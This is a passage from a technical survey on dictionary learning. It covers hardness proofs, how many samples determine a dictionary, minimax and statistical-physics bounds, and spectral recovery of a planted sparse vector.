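Tillmann's instances all have m = d. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm works for every m unless P = NP, but a case such as m = 2d could still be easy. A simple padding argument, which is not in Tillmann's paper, rules this out. We give every sample in M two extra coordinates, both zero, and add new samples that are zero in the original d coordinates and point in r different directions in the two new ones, with more than dN copies of each direction. An optimal dictionary must use one atom for each of these directions, because otherwise every copy of a missing direction would need a second coefficient. The other d atoms have to fit M. The dictionary has d + r atoms in d + 2 dimensions, so it is overcomplete when r > 2, and an optimal fit still solves the sparsification problem. However, the hard part of such an instance is still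 square, and the padding adds so many nonzeros that the approximation factor does not carry over.

Whether fitting belongs to NP is a separate question. A dictionary that can be written down is easy to check by multiplying A by X and counting the nonzeros. But the best atoms might have irrational entries, or entries with too many digits. Tillmann describes membership in NP as unknown, even for matrix sparsification. Gottlieb and Neylon cite the same thesis by McCormick as Tillmann does, but call sparsification NP-complete, which would put it in NP.

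For rational M, a short argument supports Gottlieb and Neylon's claim. Suppose some invertible B achieves the required number of zeros. For each row of B, the vectors that give zero on the same samples as that row form a subspace, and Gaussian elimination finds a basis for it with rational entries of manageable length. Writing each row in its basis turns the determinant of B into a weighted sum of determinants of matrices whose rows are basis vectors, one from each row's basis. The sum is nonzero because B is invertible, so at least one of these matrices is also invertible. That matrix has short rational entries and achieves at least as many zeros as B. The argument doesn't extend to overcomplete dictionaries, where the question seems to be open, because unknown atoms multiply unknown coefficients there and such equations may have only irrational solutions.

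### Two atoms and one nonzero

Much of the practical literature fixes the number of nonzeros per sample, k, and minimises the squared error ‖Y − AX‖². Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, prove that this problem is NP-hard even with two atoms and k = 1. In that case, encoding a sample with a known dictionary only requires trying both atoms, so the hardness must come from deciding which samples should share an atom. Encoding also takes polynomial time with m atoms and any fixed k, since there are at most mᵏ supports to try.

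The reduction uses the densest-cut problem. Given a graph with N vertices and a set E of edges, the task is to split the vertices into groups P and Q to maximize the number of edges between them, divided by |P| · |Q|. Each vertex becomes a sample and each edge a coordinate. In that coordinate, one end of the edge has the value 1, the other end has −1, and all other vertices have 0. The resulting matrix is the graph's incidence matrix.

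Suppose for now that every nonzero coefficient has to equal 1. The best atom for a group of samples is then their average, and the total squared error comes to

2|E| − N · |E(P, Q)| / (|P| · |Q|),

where |E(P, Q)| is the number of edges between the groups. The smallest error therefore corresponds to the densest cut. For a path of four vertices, the samples are (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Putting vertices 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other cuts all three edges, so the density is 3/4 and the error is 6 − 3 = 3. The next-best split isolates vertex 2 or vertex 3, with a density of 2/3 and an error of about 3.33.

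In real dictionary learning the coefficients are free, so the link to cuts no longer holds. The two group averages always point in opposite directions, because each coordinate sums to zero over all the vertices. In the example they are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5). A single atom could then represent both groups, using positive and negative coefficients, and leave the other atom for something else.

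Razaviyayn and colleagues prevent this by adding one coordinate in which every sample has the same large value, L = 6N⁷. We can rescale both atoms to have the value L there too, so a coefficient that differs from 1 by t adds L²t² to the error. In an optimal solution, |t| is at most 1/(3N⁶). The samples now all lie on a hyperplane far from the origin, and choosing an atom's direction amounts to choosing a point on that hyperplane.

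The coefficients are still not exactly 1, so the proof compares two small numbers:

- If two splits have different errors, the errors differ by at least 16/N³. The densities are fractions with denominators of at most N²/4, so they differ by at least 16/N⁴, and the formula multiplies this by N.
- Letting the coefficients vary lowers the smallest achievable error by at most 28/(3N³), or about 9.3/N³.

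The disturbance is smaller than the guaranteed spacing, so solving the free problem still gives the density of the densest cut. In the path example, L is 98,304, the guaranteed spacing is 0.25 and the disturbance is at most 0.15.

The published proof has a small mistake here. It also allows the fitting algorithm to miss the optimum by 28/(3N³), and the two errors together can reach about 18.7/N³, which exceeds the spacing. Requiring the algorithm to come within 1/N³ of the optimum repairs the proof, and the theorem still holds.

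The theorem excludes any algorithm that gets within ε of the smallest squared error in time polynomial in N, d and 1/ε. Razaviyayn and colleagues remark that, because they count 1/ε itself and not its number of digits, they have also excluded quasi-polynomial algorithms unless P = NP. This does not seem to follow, because as far as anyone knows, P ≠ NP is compatible with every problem in NP having a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Excluding such algorithms takes the stronger assumption behind Tillmann's approximation theorem. Razaviyayn and colleagues may have meant "pseudo-polynomial", the term for algorithms whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε, which the theorem does exclude because they count 1/ε itself.

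### How much precision the hardness needs

The smallest error in the densest-cut reduction is below N², and the proof requires computing it to within about 1/N³, a relative precision of roughly one part in N⁵. *Sketching Algorithms for Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Dexter, Woodruff and colleagues, 2023) gives a randomised algorithm that finds a solution within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest error for arbitrary data. If m, k and ε are constants, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in N, so the problem at this fixed precision is no longer NP-hard unless P = NP or its randomised counterpart holds.

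The algorithm replaces the N samples with a weighted subset on which every dictionary has nearly the same error as on the full data. The size of this subset grows only like log N. The algorithm then tries every way of assigning atoms to the samples in the subset. The number of assignments is exponential in log N, and so polynomial in N. For each assignment, the algorithm solves a system of polynomial inequalities to find the atoms and coefficients.

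This algorithm is too slow to run in practice. Dexter and colleagues give a running time for general m and k, and for two atoms and one nonzero the exponent of N is 64⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, if the unspecified constant in their formula is 1. But the result limits the scope of the two-atom theorem, because it shows that with a few atoms, only very precise optimisation is NP-hard.

### Data that no dictionary generated

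One objection to all these hardness theorems is that their data encode graphs or systems of equations and were not generated by a sparse dictionary with random coefficients. Generated data can be much easier. If two atoms generate noiseless samples with one nonzero coefficient each, every nonzero sample is a multiple of an atom, so any two samples that aren't parallel give the whole dictionary. The densest-cut theorem proves hardness for the same m and k. Tillmann's theorem and the algorithm by Spielman and colleagues show the same contrast for square dictionaries.

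The densest-cut instances are also strange because a single atom already fits them perfectly by any practical standard. With ten vertices, L is 60 million, and one atom along the added coordinate leaves a squared error of at most 90, out of a total squared length of about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The hard part is to minimise this tiny remaining error.

Arbitrary data usually have no small sparse dictionary. Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang (2016), in *Combinatorial rigidity of Incidence systems and Application to Dictionary learning*, show this by counting equations and unknowns. Requiring a sample in d dimensions to lie in the span of k atoms imposes d − k equations, and each atom has d − 1 free parameters once its length is fixed. Fitting N samples in general position with m atoms therefore requires m(d − 1) ≥ N(d − k). For d = 100, k = 5 and N = 10,000, that means at least 9,596 atoms, only slightly fewer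 than the 10,000 in the trivial dictionary with one atom per sample. A dataset of this size that 500 atoms fit exactly is therefore far from general position.

A promise that a sparse dictionary exists does not by itself make fitting easy. Suppose an algorithm could find a dictionary with at most K nonzeros whenever one exists. We could then solve the general problem by running it for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping each run at its time limit and counting the nonzeros in the output. The efficient algorithms for generated data also rely on how the coefficients are distributed. A later section examines data between the random and the worst case.

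### Allowing a larger dictionary

Bhaskara and Tai (2019), in *Approximate Guarantees for Dictionary Learning*, keep the data arbitrary but let the algorithm use more atoms and nonzeros. They assume that some m atoms fit the data reasonably well with k nonzeros per sample, and that the squared length of each coefficient vector x is at most Λ times that of its sample. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a dictionary whose squared error exceeds that of these m atoms by at most ε times the data's total squared length. Up to constants, the dictionary has mk²Λ³/ε⁵ atoms, and each sample uses k²Λ²/ε⁴ of them.

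The algorithm adds one atom at a time. At each step it finds a direction that has a large inner product with the remainders of many samples, makes this direction an atom, and subtracts it from those samples. It only needs to try the remainders themselves as directions, because one of them is always good enough. The learned atoms are thus remainders of individual samples and may look nothing like the atoms in the dictionary that is assumed to exist. Bhaskara and Tai accept this because compression and denoising only require an accurate reconstruction. It would not be acceptable in interpretability, where the atoms themselves are the object of interest.

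The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. For k = 10, Λ = 1 and a very loose ε of 0.5, it allows, ignoring constants, 1,600 nonzeros per sample and 3,200 times as many atoms as promised. With ε = 0.1, the number of nonzeros per sample rises to a million.

Bhaskara and Tai state that some dependence on a power of 1/ε is unavoidable, citing Tillmann. They also cite a theorem by Foster and colleagues, but neither theorem directly covers their setting. Tillmann's requires an exact fit with a fixed number of atoms, and the paper lists versions with noise as open problems. The theorem by Foster and colleagues allows errors and extra atoms, but only for encoding with a known dictionary.

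They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a direction within constant factors of the best one at each step, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability takes exponential time. This again shows hardness only for a step inside one algorithm, and a different algorithm might not need that step.

The survey *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (2021) still cites Tillmann's theorem as the standard reference for hardness, and reports no general-purpose exact method for dictionary learning. The problem might be easier under the stronger promise that the data have only one sparsest dictionary, up to order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) gives conditions that guarantee this. Some of them are NP-hard to check, and the paper leaves open whether finding the dictionary is also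 hard.

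## Finding how much data suffices in principle

A dictionary learning algorithm may fail because it has too little data rather than too little computing time. A statistical-computational gap can exist only where the samples determine the dictionary, so the first step is to find how many samples an algorithm with unlimited time would need. The known answers range from roughly m to powers of m that grow with k, depending on assumptions about the coefficients and noise.

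### The spark condition

The oldest uniqueness results assume that no two different coefficient vectors with at most k nonzeros give the same sample. This is the spark condition, and it holds exactly when every 2k atoms are linearly independent. (The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent.)

In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar give an example of a dictionary that fails the condition for k = 2. Its first five atoms, a₁ to a₅, are the standard basis vectors of a five-dimensional space, and the sixth, a₆, points along (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). If a₆ is left unscaled, a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅, so a₁ + a₃ = a₆ − a₅. The sample a₁ + a₃ therefore has two encodings with two atoms each.

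Such failures are rare. If d is at least 2k, a matrix with entries drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfies the condition with probability one. For k = 10, twenty dimensions are then enough, however many atoms there are. But this assumes exact arithmetic and no noise. For accurate recovery of x in practice, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) quotes the usual requirement that d be at least a constant times k log(m/k).

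### Ruling out every other dictionary

With k = 1, one nonzero sample per atom is enough, because each such sample already points along its atom.

For larger k, a single sample no longer reveals an atom, but k samples with the same support generally reveal the k-dimensional subspace that the active atoms span. Another dictionary might group the samples differently, and Hillar and Sommer handle this by counting. There are C(m, k) ways to choose a support of k atoms out of m. If the data contain k · C(m, k) samples from one support, then any other dictionary must use a single support for at least k of them, so k of its atoms span the same subspace. Intersecting such subspaces gives the atoms. For example, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 2 and 3 in the line of atom 2.

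An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, needs fewer samples, but it only compares A with other dictionaries that also satisfy the spark condition and whose coefficients meet further requirements. One would have to check these requirements for any dictionary an algorithm returns. Hillar and Sommer drop them, and Garfinkle and Hillar also allow noise. If the noise is small enough, the error in the atoms is proportional to it.

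| Theorem | Sufficient number of samples | m = 6, k = 2 | m = 1,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | 45 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer | k · C(m, k)² | 450 | 6.9 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m | 96 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

Garfinkle and Hillar's count is smaller than Hillar and Sommer's because the data need to contain only m different supports. For example, the atoms can be arranged in a ring, with each run of k neighbours as a support. For the six atoms above, the supports are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and so on up to {6, 1}, with 16 samples from each. No two of these supports together make up the dependent set {1, 3, 5, 6}, so the samples determine the dictionary even though the spark condition fails and the sample a₁ + a₃ remains ambiguous.

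The theorem also covers a learner who overestimates m. Suppose 100 atoms form a 10 × 10 grid and the supports are its rows and columns. If the learner fits the data with 105 atoms, these must include at least 95 of the true atoms, up to noise.

For random data, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random samples from each support are enough with probability one. They also claim that if the supports are drawn uniformly, (k + 1)/β · C(m, k) samples suffice with failure probability β. The derivation treats every way of dividing the samples among the supports as equally likely, which is not true of independent draws. For m = 100, k = 2 and β = 0.5, the formula gives an average of six samples for each of the 4,950 supports. About 300 supports would then have fewer than the three samples the proof requires. For fixed β and k, the number of samples needed to give every support k + 1 samples grows like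 C(m, k) log C(m, k).

All these counts suffice, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations, a small fraction of their count was almost always enough. If the dictionary has at most d atoms, the binomial factor is unnecessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* proves that on the order of m³ suitably placed samples suffice if each coefficient vector has only a constant number of zeros, and on the order of m if a fixed proportion of its entries are zero.

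### Random coefficients

Random coefficients also greatly reduce the number of samples required. Spielman and colleagues derive their d log d count for square dictionaries without noise from the rows of X, each of which lists one atom's coefficients across all samples. Since X = A⁻¹Y, the rows of X and the rows of Y span the same space. If each atom is active in 1% of samples, a combination of two rows of X is nonzero in about 2% of them. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest nonzero vectors that can be formed from the rows of Y, and d log d samples are enough for this to hold across all combinations at once.

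No method can recover an atom that never appears. If each atom is active in a fraction ρ of samples, seeing every atom at least once takes about (1/ρ) log d samples. For d = 1,000, that is about 6,900 samples when k = 1 but about 690 when k = 10. The second number is below the 1,000 samples needed to span the space, so this argument gives a tight bound only for very sparse coefficients.

Spielman and colleagues proved that their fast algorithm works with about d² log² d samples, and they conjectured that d log d would suffice. Adamczak (2016), in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*, proved this for a version of the algorithm. In the sparsity range it covers, k up to about √d, an efficient algorithm therefore needs at most a constant factor more samples than an inefficient one. For k above about √(d log d), algorithms of this kind fail although the data still determine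 the dictionary. This does not establish a computational gap, because other algorithms, such as Novikov's, work for much larger k.

Some overcomplete dictionaries can also be recovered efficiently from little data. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) gives an efficient algorithm that needs on the order of m(log m + log d) samples. However, exact recovery requires k to be at most of order d^(1/5) and m^(1/6). Ignoring constants, this limits k to about 5 when d = 10,000 and m = 20,000.

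### Noisy samples

With noise, no finite number of samples determines A exactly, so theorems bound the error instead. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve over a given class of dictionaries. *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2015) measures the error as the expected value of ‖Â − A‖², the sum of the squared errors of all the atoms.

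Their proof picks a large finite set of dictionaries that are well separated but hard to tell apart from data. An estimator with a small enough error would always identify the right member of the set. N noisy samples contain only a limited amount of information, and if that is less than the information needed to pick out one member, the estimator must sometimes be wrong. When N is large enough, their main theorem gives

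error ≥ (1/320) · m/(SNR · N · d) · (m(d − 1)/10 − 1),

where SNR is the average squared length of Ax divided by that of the noise. The supports here are uniformly random and the nonzero coefficients independent. (The corollary in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which does not seem to follow. With unit-length atoms, the average squared length of Ax is exactly k times the variance of a nonzero coefficient, and inserting this into the theorem gives the formula above.)

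For d = 1,000, m = 2,000 and an SNR of 1, the bound is about 1,249/N. Keeping the average squared error per atom to 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of about 6°, limits the total to 20, so N must be at least 62. This requirement is very weak, because seeing every atom at least once takes about 1,500 samples when k = 10.

Most of the bound's weakness comes from its constants. Jung and colleagues compare the problem with estimating m(d − 1) numbers directly from noisy observations, for which the standard formula gives a total error of about m²/(SNR · N). By that formula, the same accuracy would take about 200,000 samples. But even this figure leaves out the main difficulty of dictionary learning, since the proof assumes the estimator knows all the coefficients. A separate bound assumes it knows only the supports, and grows like 1/SNR² as the signal weakens. That bound also assumes Gaussian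 coefficients, and at d = 1,000 it exceeds the first bound only when the noise is about 40,000 times as strong as the signal.

Jung and colleagues conclude that N must grow like m² at a fixed SNR. *DB-KSVD* (2025), which applies dictionary learning to high-dimensional embeddings, repeats the claim that the data needed grows quadratically with the number of atoms. The m² rate applies when the permitted total error is fixed. If the permitted error per atom is fixed instead, the total error may grow with m, and the bound only requires N to grow linearly.

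Jung and colleagues show that a simple method can match the scaling of their bound at low SNR if the dictionary is square and close to a known one, and the nonzero coefficients are ±1. For overcomplete dictionaries with noise, they cite a result that on the order of m³d samples guarantee a local minimum of a common training objective near the true dictionary. That is far more than m², and the result does not show that an algorithm will find this minimum.

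*Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) gives a later lower bound, which instead concerns how well the learned dictionary reconstructs new samples. Its hard case consists of single atoms plus Gaussian noise. The paper shows that a low-rank constraint on the coefficients cannot reduce the worst-case number of samples required by more than logarithmic factors. The constraint still reduces test error in the paper's experiments, which the paper attributes to easier optimisation. A method that works better on the same data may therefore have overcome a computational obstacle rather than a statistical one.

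### Predictions from statistical physics

Locating a gap requires thresholds more precise than these bounds. For noiseless samples, the equation count by Sitharam and colleagues roughly indicates where the threshold might be. The equations outnumber the unknowns once N exceeds m(d − 1)/(d − k), which is about 2,020 for d = 1,000, m = 2,000 and k = 10. This count does not prove uniqueness, but it is a reason to study what happens when d, m and N grow in proportion.

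*Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues, 2014) uses methods from statistical physics to find how much data suffices in principle. The entries of A and X are random and independent, and the estimator is given their distributions. The analysis compares the smallest error any estimator can achieve with the error of approximate message passing, a fast algorithm.

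Approximate message passing improves its estimates in rounds. It multiplies the data by the current estimates, which combines many weak pieces of evidence about each unknown entry. It then adjusts each result using the known distribution, for instance by shrinking small coefficients towards zero. A correction term removes evidence that repeats the previous estimate. In problems where the theory is exact, the remaining errors behave like fresh Gaussian noise, so a recursion for a few numbers predicts the error after each round.

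This recursion divides the range of parameters into three regions. In the impossible region, even the best estimator has a large error. In the easy region, message passing achieves the best possible error. In the hard region, an accurate estimate exists but message passing does not reach it. Suppose the recursion can settle at an error of 0.8 or 0.01. An algorithm with no initial knowledge of A starts with an error near 1 and stops improving at 0.8, even if the best estimator achieves 0.01. Calling the region hard assumes that no other fast algorithm does better.

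### Why the first equations were inexact

Message passing was already well understood for a fixed number of hidden directions. But when the number of atoms grows with the dimension, the equations of Kabashima and colleagues omit important correlations. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), their older calculation amounts to treating the entries of a product matrix as independent Gaussians.

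A symmetric example shows what this misses. Let X have d rows and m columns of independent standard Gaussians, and let S = XXᵀ. Any two different entries above the diagonal of S are uncorrelated, so they look independent when compared only in pairs. But the product S₁₂S₂₃S₃₁ has mean m, whereas the product of three independent mean-zero Gaussians has mean 0. Each such triple has a small effect, but there are about d³/6 of them. When m is proportional to d, a rough count suggests that their combined effect is of order d², as large as that of the individual entries.

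*Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues, 2021) derives the corrections systematically by expanding the equations in a series. Stopping at second order gives the approximation of Kabashima and colleagues. The paper tests the expansion on denoising, where the best estimator is known for some distributions. Denoising means estimating the product matrix from a noisy observation without separating its factors, so the correction did not immediately produce a new phase diagram for recovering A.

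In *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (2021), Barbier and Macris combined random matrix theory with a method from physics to calculate the best achievable error. Simulations in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (Barbier and colleagues, 2024) then pointed to a sharp transition between denoising and factorisation. *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025) describes the transition as first-order, meaning the error jumps instead of falling gradually. On one side of the transition, an estimator can denoise the product matrix but cannot separate its factors. In other problems, such a jump usually comes with a hard region, because algorithms that start without information stay in the state with the larger error.

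*Statistical physics of deep learning* includes some of the missing correlations, but it is about training neural networks, and it still relies on the replica method, a standard physics calculation that is not fully rigorous. Rigorous results exist for fewer hidden directions. In *Equivalence of Fixed-Rank and Rank-One Even-Order Symmetric Tensor Factorization*, Morsi and Rahman (2026) describe a theorem by Barbier, Ko and Rahman about a symmetric matrix with a fixed number of hidden directions whose entries are independent with mean zero. In the limit of large matrices, the quantity that determines the information in the data is the same as for a single direction. Morsi and Rahman extend this result to tensors of even order. Neither theorem applies to an overcomplete dictionary, because it has more atoms than dimensions. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026)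 describes even denoising as largely open for general matrices whose rank grows with the dimension.

### No proved gap for whole dictionaries

The uniqueness results, the d log d sample count and the minimax bounds are proved, but the phase diagrams for m proportional to d are predictions, and the first of them came from equations now known to be inexact. Proving a gap for whole dictionaries requires showing, for a single model, that N samples determine A and that efficient algorithms fail with the same N. No theorem yet establishes both, even when "efficient algorithms" is restricted to a broad family such as low-degree polynomials. Most of the rigorous evidence for gaps comes from the problem of finding one hidden sparse direction, where the statistical limit is much better understood.

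## Reducing the problem to one hidden sparse direction

In the random model of Spielman and colleagues, recovering a square dictionary amounts to finding sparse vectors in a known subspace, because the rows of X, one per atom, are the sparsest vectors in the row space of Y (the space its rows span). An algorithm that finds all d rows can then solve for A.

Finding the sparsest vector in an arbitrary subspace is NP-hard, so Spielman and colleagues minimise the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzeros. To exclude the zero vector, they pick a sample i and require the i-th entry of the answer to be 1, which gives a linear program. A row of X meets this requirement after division by its i-th entry, and the division shrinks the row most when that entry is large. The program therefore tends to return the row of the atom with the largest coefficient in sample i. Running it for many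 samples gives all the rows.

The observation does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries. A combination wᵀY equals a single row of X only if w is perpendicular to every other atom. When there are more atoms than dimensions, the other atoms usually span the whole space, so only w = 0 is perpendicular to all of them. In the earlier example of three atoms in a plane, no nonzero vector is perpendicular to two of them.

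### One sparse vector among Gaussian ones

*Scaling Law for Recovering the Sparsest Element in a Subspace* (Demanet and Hand, 2013) replaced the row space of a dictionary with a simpler random subspace. Its planted sparse vector model has one vector v with N entries, about ρN of them nonzero, and d − 1 vectors whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. The algorithm receives some basis of the subspace these d vectors span and must find v up to scale.

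Two distributions are common for the entries of v. One is the Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient model, with variance 1/ρ for the nonzero entries. The other is Bernoulli–Rademacher, where each nonzero entry is +1/√ρ or −1/√ρ with equal probability. Both give entries of variance 1, so v is about as long as the Gaussian vectors.

Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, show that this is a problem about samples. Put the d vectors side by side as the columns of an N × d matrix, with v first. Row i contains vᵢ followed by d − 1 independent Gaussians. Now multiply the matrix by a random rotation, which hides v among the columns. The rotation turns the first coordinate axis into some unit vector u, and the Gaussians remain independent and Gaussian in the directions perpendicular to u. Row i therefore becomes

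yᵢ = vᵢu + Gaussian noise perpendicular to u.

The rows are N samples in d dimensions that look like standard Gaussian noise in every direction except u. Finding u is non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA). Knowing u is enough to compute v, because vᵢ is the inner product of yᵢ with u. In dictionary terms, u is an atom and v lists its coefficients. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (Ding and Hua, 2023) proves that the equivalence still holds when v is noisy.

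For d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.01, the coefficient vᵢ is zero in 99% of the samples and has a typical size of 10 in the rest. The squared length of a sample is about 4,096, with random fluctuations of about 90, and an active atom adds about 100 on average. Many samples that contain the atom are therefore noticeably long. At ρ = 0.1, an active atom adds only about 10, which is too little to notice in a single sample. Mao and Wein mention that picking out the longest samples works when ρ is well below 1/√d, which is 1/64 here.

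The model has one sparse vector and one non-Gaussian direction, and everything else is Gaussian. This leaves out a major feature of dictionary learning, where the other d − 1 vectors in the row space are sparse too, so the data have many non-Gaussian directions at once.

### Why the fourth moment is the first to help

An algorithm can find u only through some statistic that differs between u and the other directions. Each vᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian. The mean of vᵢ³ is also 0, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Means, covariances and third moments therefore carry no information about u. Principal component analysis, which looks for directions of high variance, fails because the expected covariance matrix is the identity for every u.

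In the Bernoulli–Gaussian version, the average of vᵢ⁴ is 3/ρ, which is 30 at ρ = 0.1, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. The fourth moment is the first informative one, so q = 4 in the notation used here.

For Bernoulli–Rademacher vectors the fourth moment is 1/ρ, which equals the Gaussian value of 3 when ρ = 1/3. Fourth moments then cannot distinguish the hidden vector from a Gaussian one. Mao and Wein report that a later method by Dudeja and Hsu uses sixth moments and needs N well above d³. A vector with ρ = 1/3 is therefore harder for moment methods than one with no zeros, whose fourth moment of 1 is clearly below 3.

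The symmetry between positive and negative values also matters, because without it averaging the samples can reveal u. One theorem in *Finding a sparse vector in a subspace* (Qu, Sun and Wright, 2014) assumes a planted vector whose nonzero entries all equal the same positive number. For such a vector, the average sample has a component of about √ρ along u and random noise of length about √(d/N), so averaging finds u once N is well above d/ρ. For d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1, d/ρ is about 41,000. In a full dictionary with nonnegative coefficients, averaging would give only a sum of all the atoms.

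### The spectral method

Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2015), in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, found a fast way to use the fourth moment. Mao and Wein analyse a slight variant, which works as follows:

1. Transform the data linearly so that their second-moment matrix, the average of yᵢyᵢᵀ, is exactly the identity. In the subspace picture, this means choosing an orthonormal basis, up to scale.
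2. Give each sample the weight wᵢ = ‖yᵢ‖² − (d − 1), which is roughly its excess squared length.
3. Form the d × d matrix M = (1/N) Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ − 3I.
4. Compute the eigenvector û whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.
5. Estimate each vᵢ by the inner product of û and yᵢ, and set the small estimates to zero.

Long samples get a large positive weight and short ones a negative weight. Samples with a large coefficient along u are slightly longer than average, so the weighted matrix is larger along u than along other directions, even though no single sample reveals u.

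To see this exactly, take u or any unit vector e perpendicular to it, and measure M along that direction. The squared length of a sample is its squared component in that direction plus the squared length of the rest. The rest is independent of the component and averages d − 1, so the term d − 1 in the weight cancels it. What remains is the fourth moment in that direction, minus 3. Along any e perpendicular to u this is 3 − 3 = 0, and along u it is 3/ρ − 3 for Bernoulli–Gaussian data. The expected matrix is therefore

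(3/ρ − 3)uuᵀ,

and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is u. At ρ = 0.1 the eigenvalue is 27. For a Bernoulli–Rademacher vector with ρ above 1/3 the eigenvalue is negative, which is why step 4 uses absolute values.

With finitely many samples, M also contains random error. The weights fluctuate by about √d, each sample has length √d, and averaging over N samples leaves an error of size about d/√N. The planted direction stands out if 1/ρ is much larger than d/√N, or

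N ≫ ρ²d².

With a million samples, d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1, the error is about 4, ignoring constants, compared with an eigenvalue of 27.

Subtracting the average squared length in step 2 greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Hopkins and colleagues first consider using ‖yᵢ‖² itself as the weight. The weights are then all close to d, so M is approximately d times the sample covariance matrix. The sampling error in the covariance is about √(d/N), and multiplying it by d obscures the signal unless N is well above ρ²d³. For d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1, this threshold is about 690 million samples, compared with 168,000 after the subtraction.

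The idea for the matrix came from a much slower algorithm. The sum of the fourth powers of the inner products x·yᵢ is unusually large when x = u, and a sum-of-squares program can use this fact through a d² × d² matrix. For d = 4,096, that matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Hopkins and colleagues add up certain blocks of it, which is called taking a partial trace, to get a d × d matrix with only 17 million entries. The subtraction keeps errors from accumulating when the blocks are added. The running time falls to about Nd, which is nearly proportional to the size of the data.

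Mao and Wein prove that every estimate in step 5 is accurate, which is stronger than showing that the total error is small. For Bernoulli–Rademacher vectors, one can recover v exactly, up to a common sign and scale, by keeping only the estimates at least half as large as the largest one. A Bernoulli–Gaussian vector has some nonzero entries very close to zero, which thresholding cannot distinguish from true zeros.

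The method also tolerates noise. Mao and Wein note that adding the same amount of Gaussian noise in every direction gives another instance of the problem, with a blurred v. If the noise has variance 1, the same as the data, rescaling the total variance to 1 divides the excess fourth moment by 4. The required N grows with the inverse square of that excess, so the method needs about 16 times as many samples.

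### How many samples each method needs

With unlimited computing time, an algorithm can search the subspace for the vector of a given length with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is called ℓ1/ℓ2 minimisation. This sum is about 0.8N for a Gaussian vector with squared length N and about 0.8√ρ·N for a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector of the same length, or 0.25N at ρ = 0.1. Qu and colleagues prove that the search recovers v when ρ is below some constant and N is at least a constant times d. But fixing the length makes the problem nonconvex, and no known efficient algorithm solves it in general.

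Demanet and Hand avoid the nonconvexity by fixing one entry at 1, as Spielman and colleagues do, and solving N linear programs. This limits how large ρ can be. If the nonzero entries of v all have the same size, rescaling them to ±1 gives an absolute sum of ρN. But the subspace also contains a dense vector that satisfies the same constraint, whose entries are the inner products of yᵢ with every sample, divided by ‖yᵢ‖². Its i-th entry is 1 and the others have size about 1/√d, so its absolute sum is about 0.8N/√d. For d = 4,096, this is 0.0125N. At ρ = 0.1 the planted vector has a larger sum, 0.1N, so it does not minimize the linear program. At ρ = 0.01 its sum is 0.01N, slightly smaller than the dense vector's. Demanet and Hand prove that the approach cannot work in general for ρ above the order of 1/√d.

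Qu and colleagues overcome this limit with an alternating method. Each step computes the inner product of a candidate direction with every sample, shrinks these numbers towards zero and sets the smallest to zero. The next candidate is the sum of the samples, weighted by the results. The samples themselves serve as starting points, because a sample that contains the atom points slightly towards u. For d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1, the cosine of its angle to u is about 0.05, compared with about 0.016 for a random direction. A linear program then turns the approximate answer into an exact one. The proof needs N to be at least of order d⁴ log d.

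The sum-of-squares algorithm in *Rounding Sum-of-Squares Relaxations* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2013) predates the alternating method but needs only N of order ρd². Its drawback is its running time, which Qu and colleagues estimate at about N⁷, or some 4 × 10⁴³ steps for N = 1.7 million. Hopkins and colleagues made the computation fast but proved success only for N well above d². Mao and Wein lowered the required N to ρ²d² by analysing more carefully how the transformation in step 1 changes the lengths of the samples.

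The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its last two columns are for d = 4,096.

| Method | Largest ρ | Order of N | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1/ℓ2 minimisation, not efficient (Qu and colleagues) | constant | d | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Linear programming (Demanet and Hand) | 1/√d | d | ρ too large | 4,096 |
| Alternating directions (Qu and colleagues) | constant | d⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
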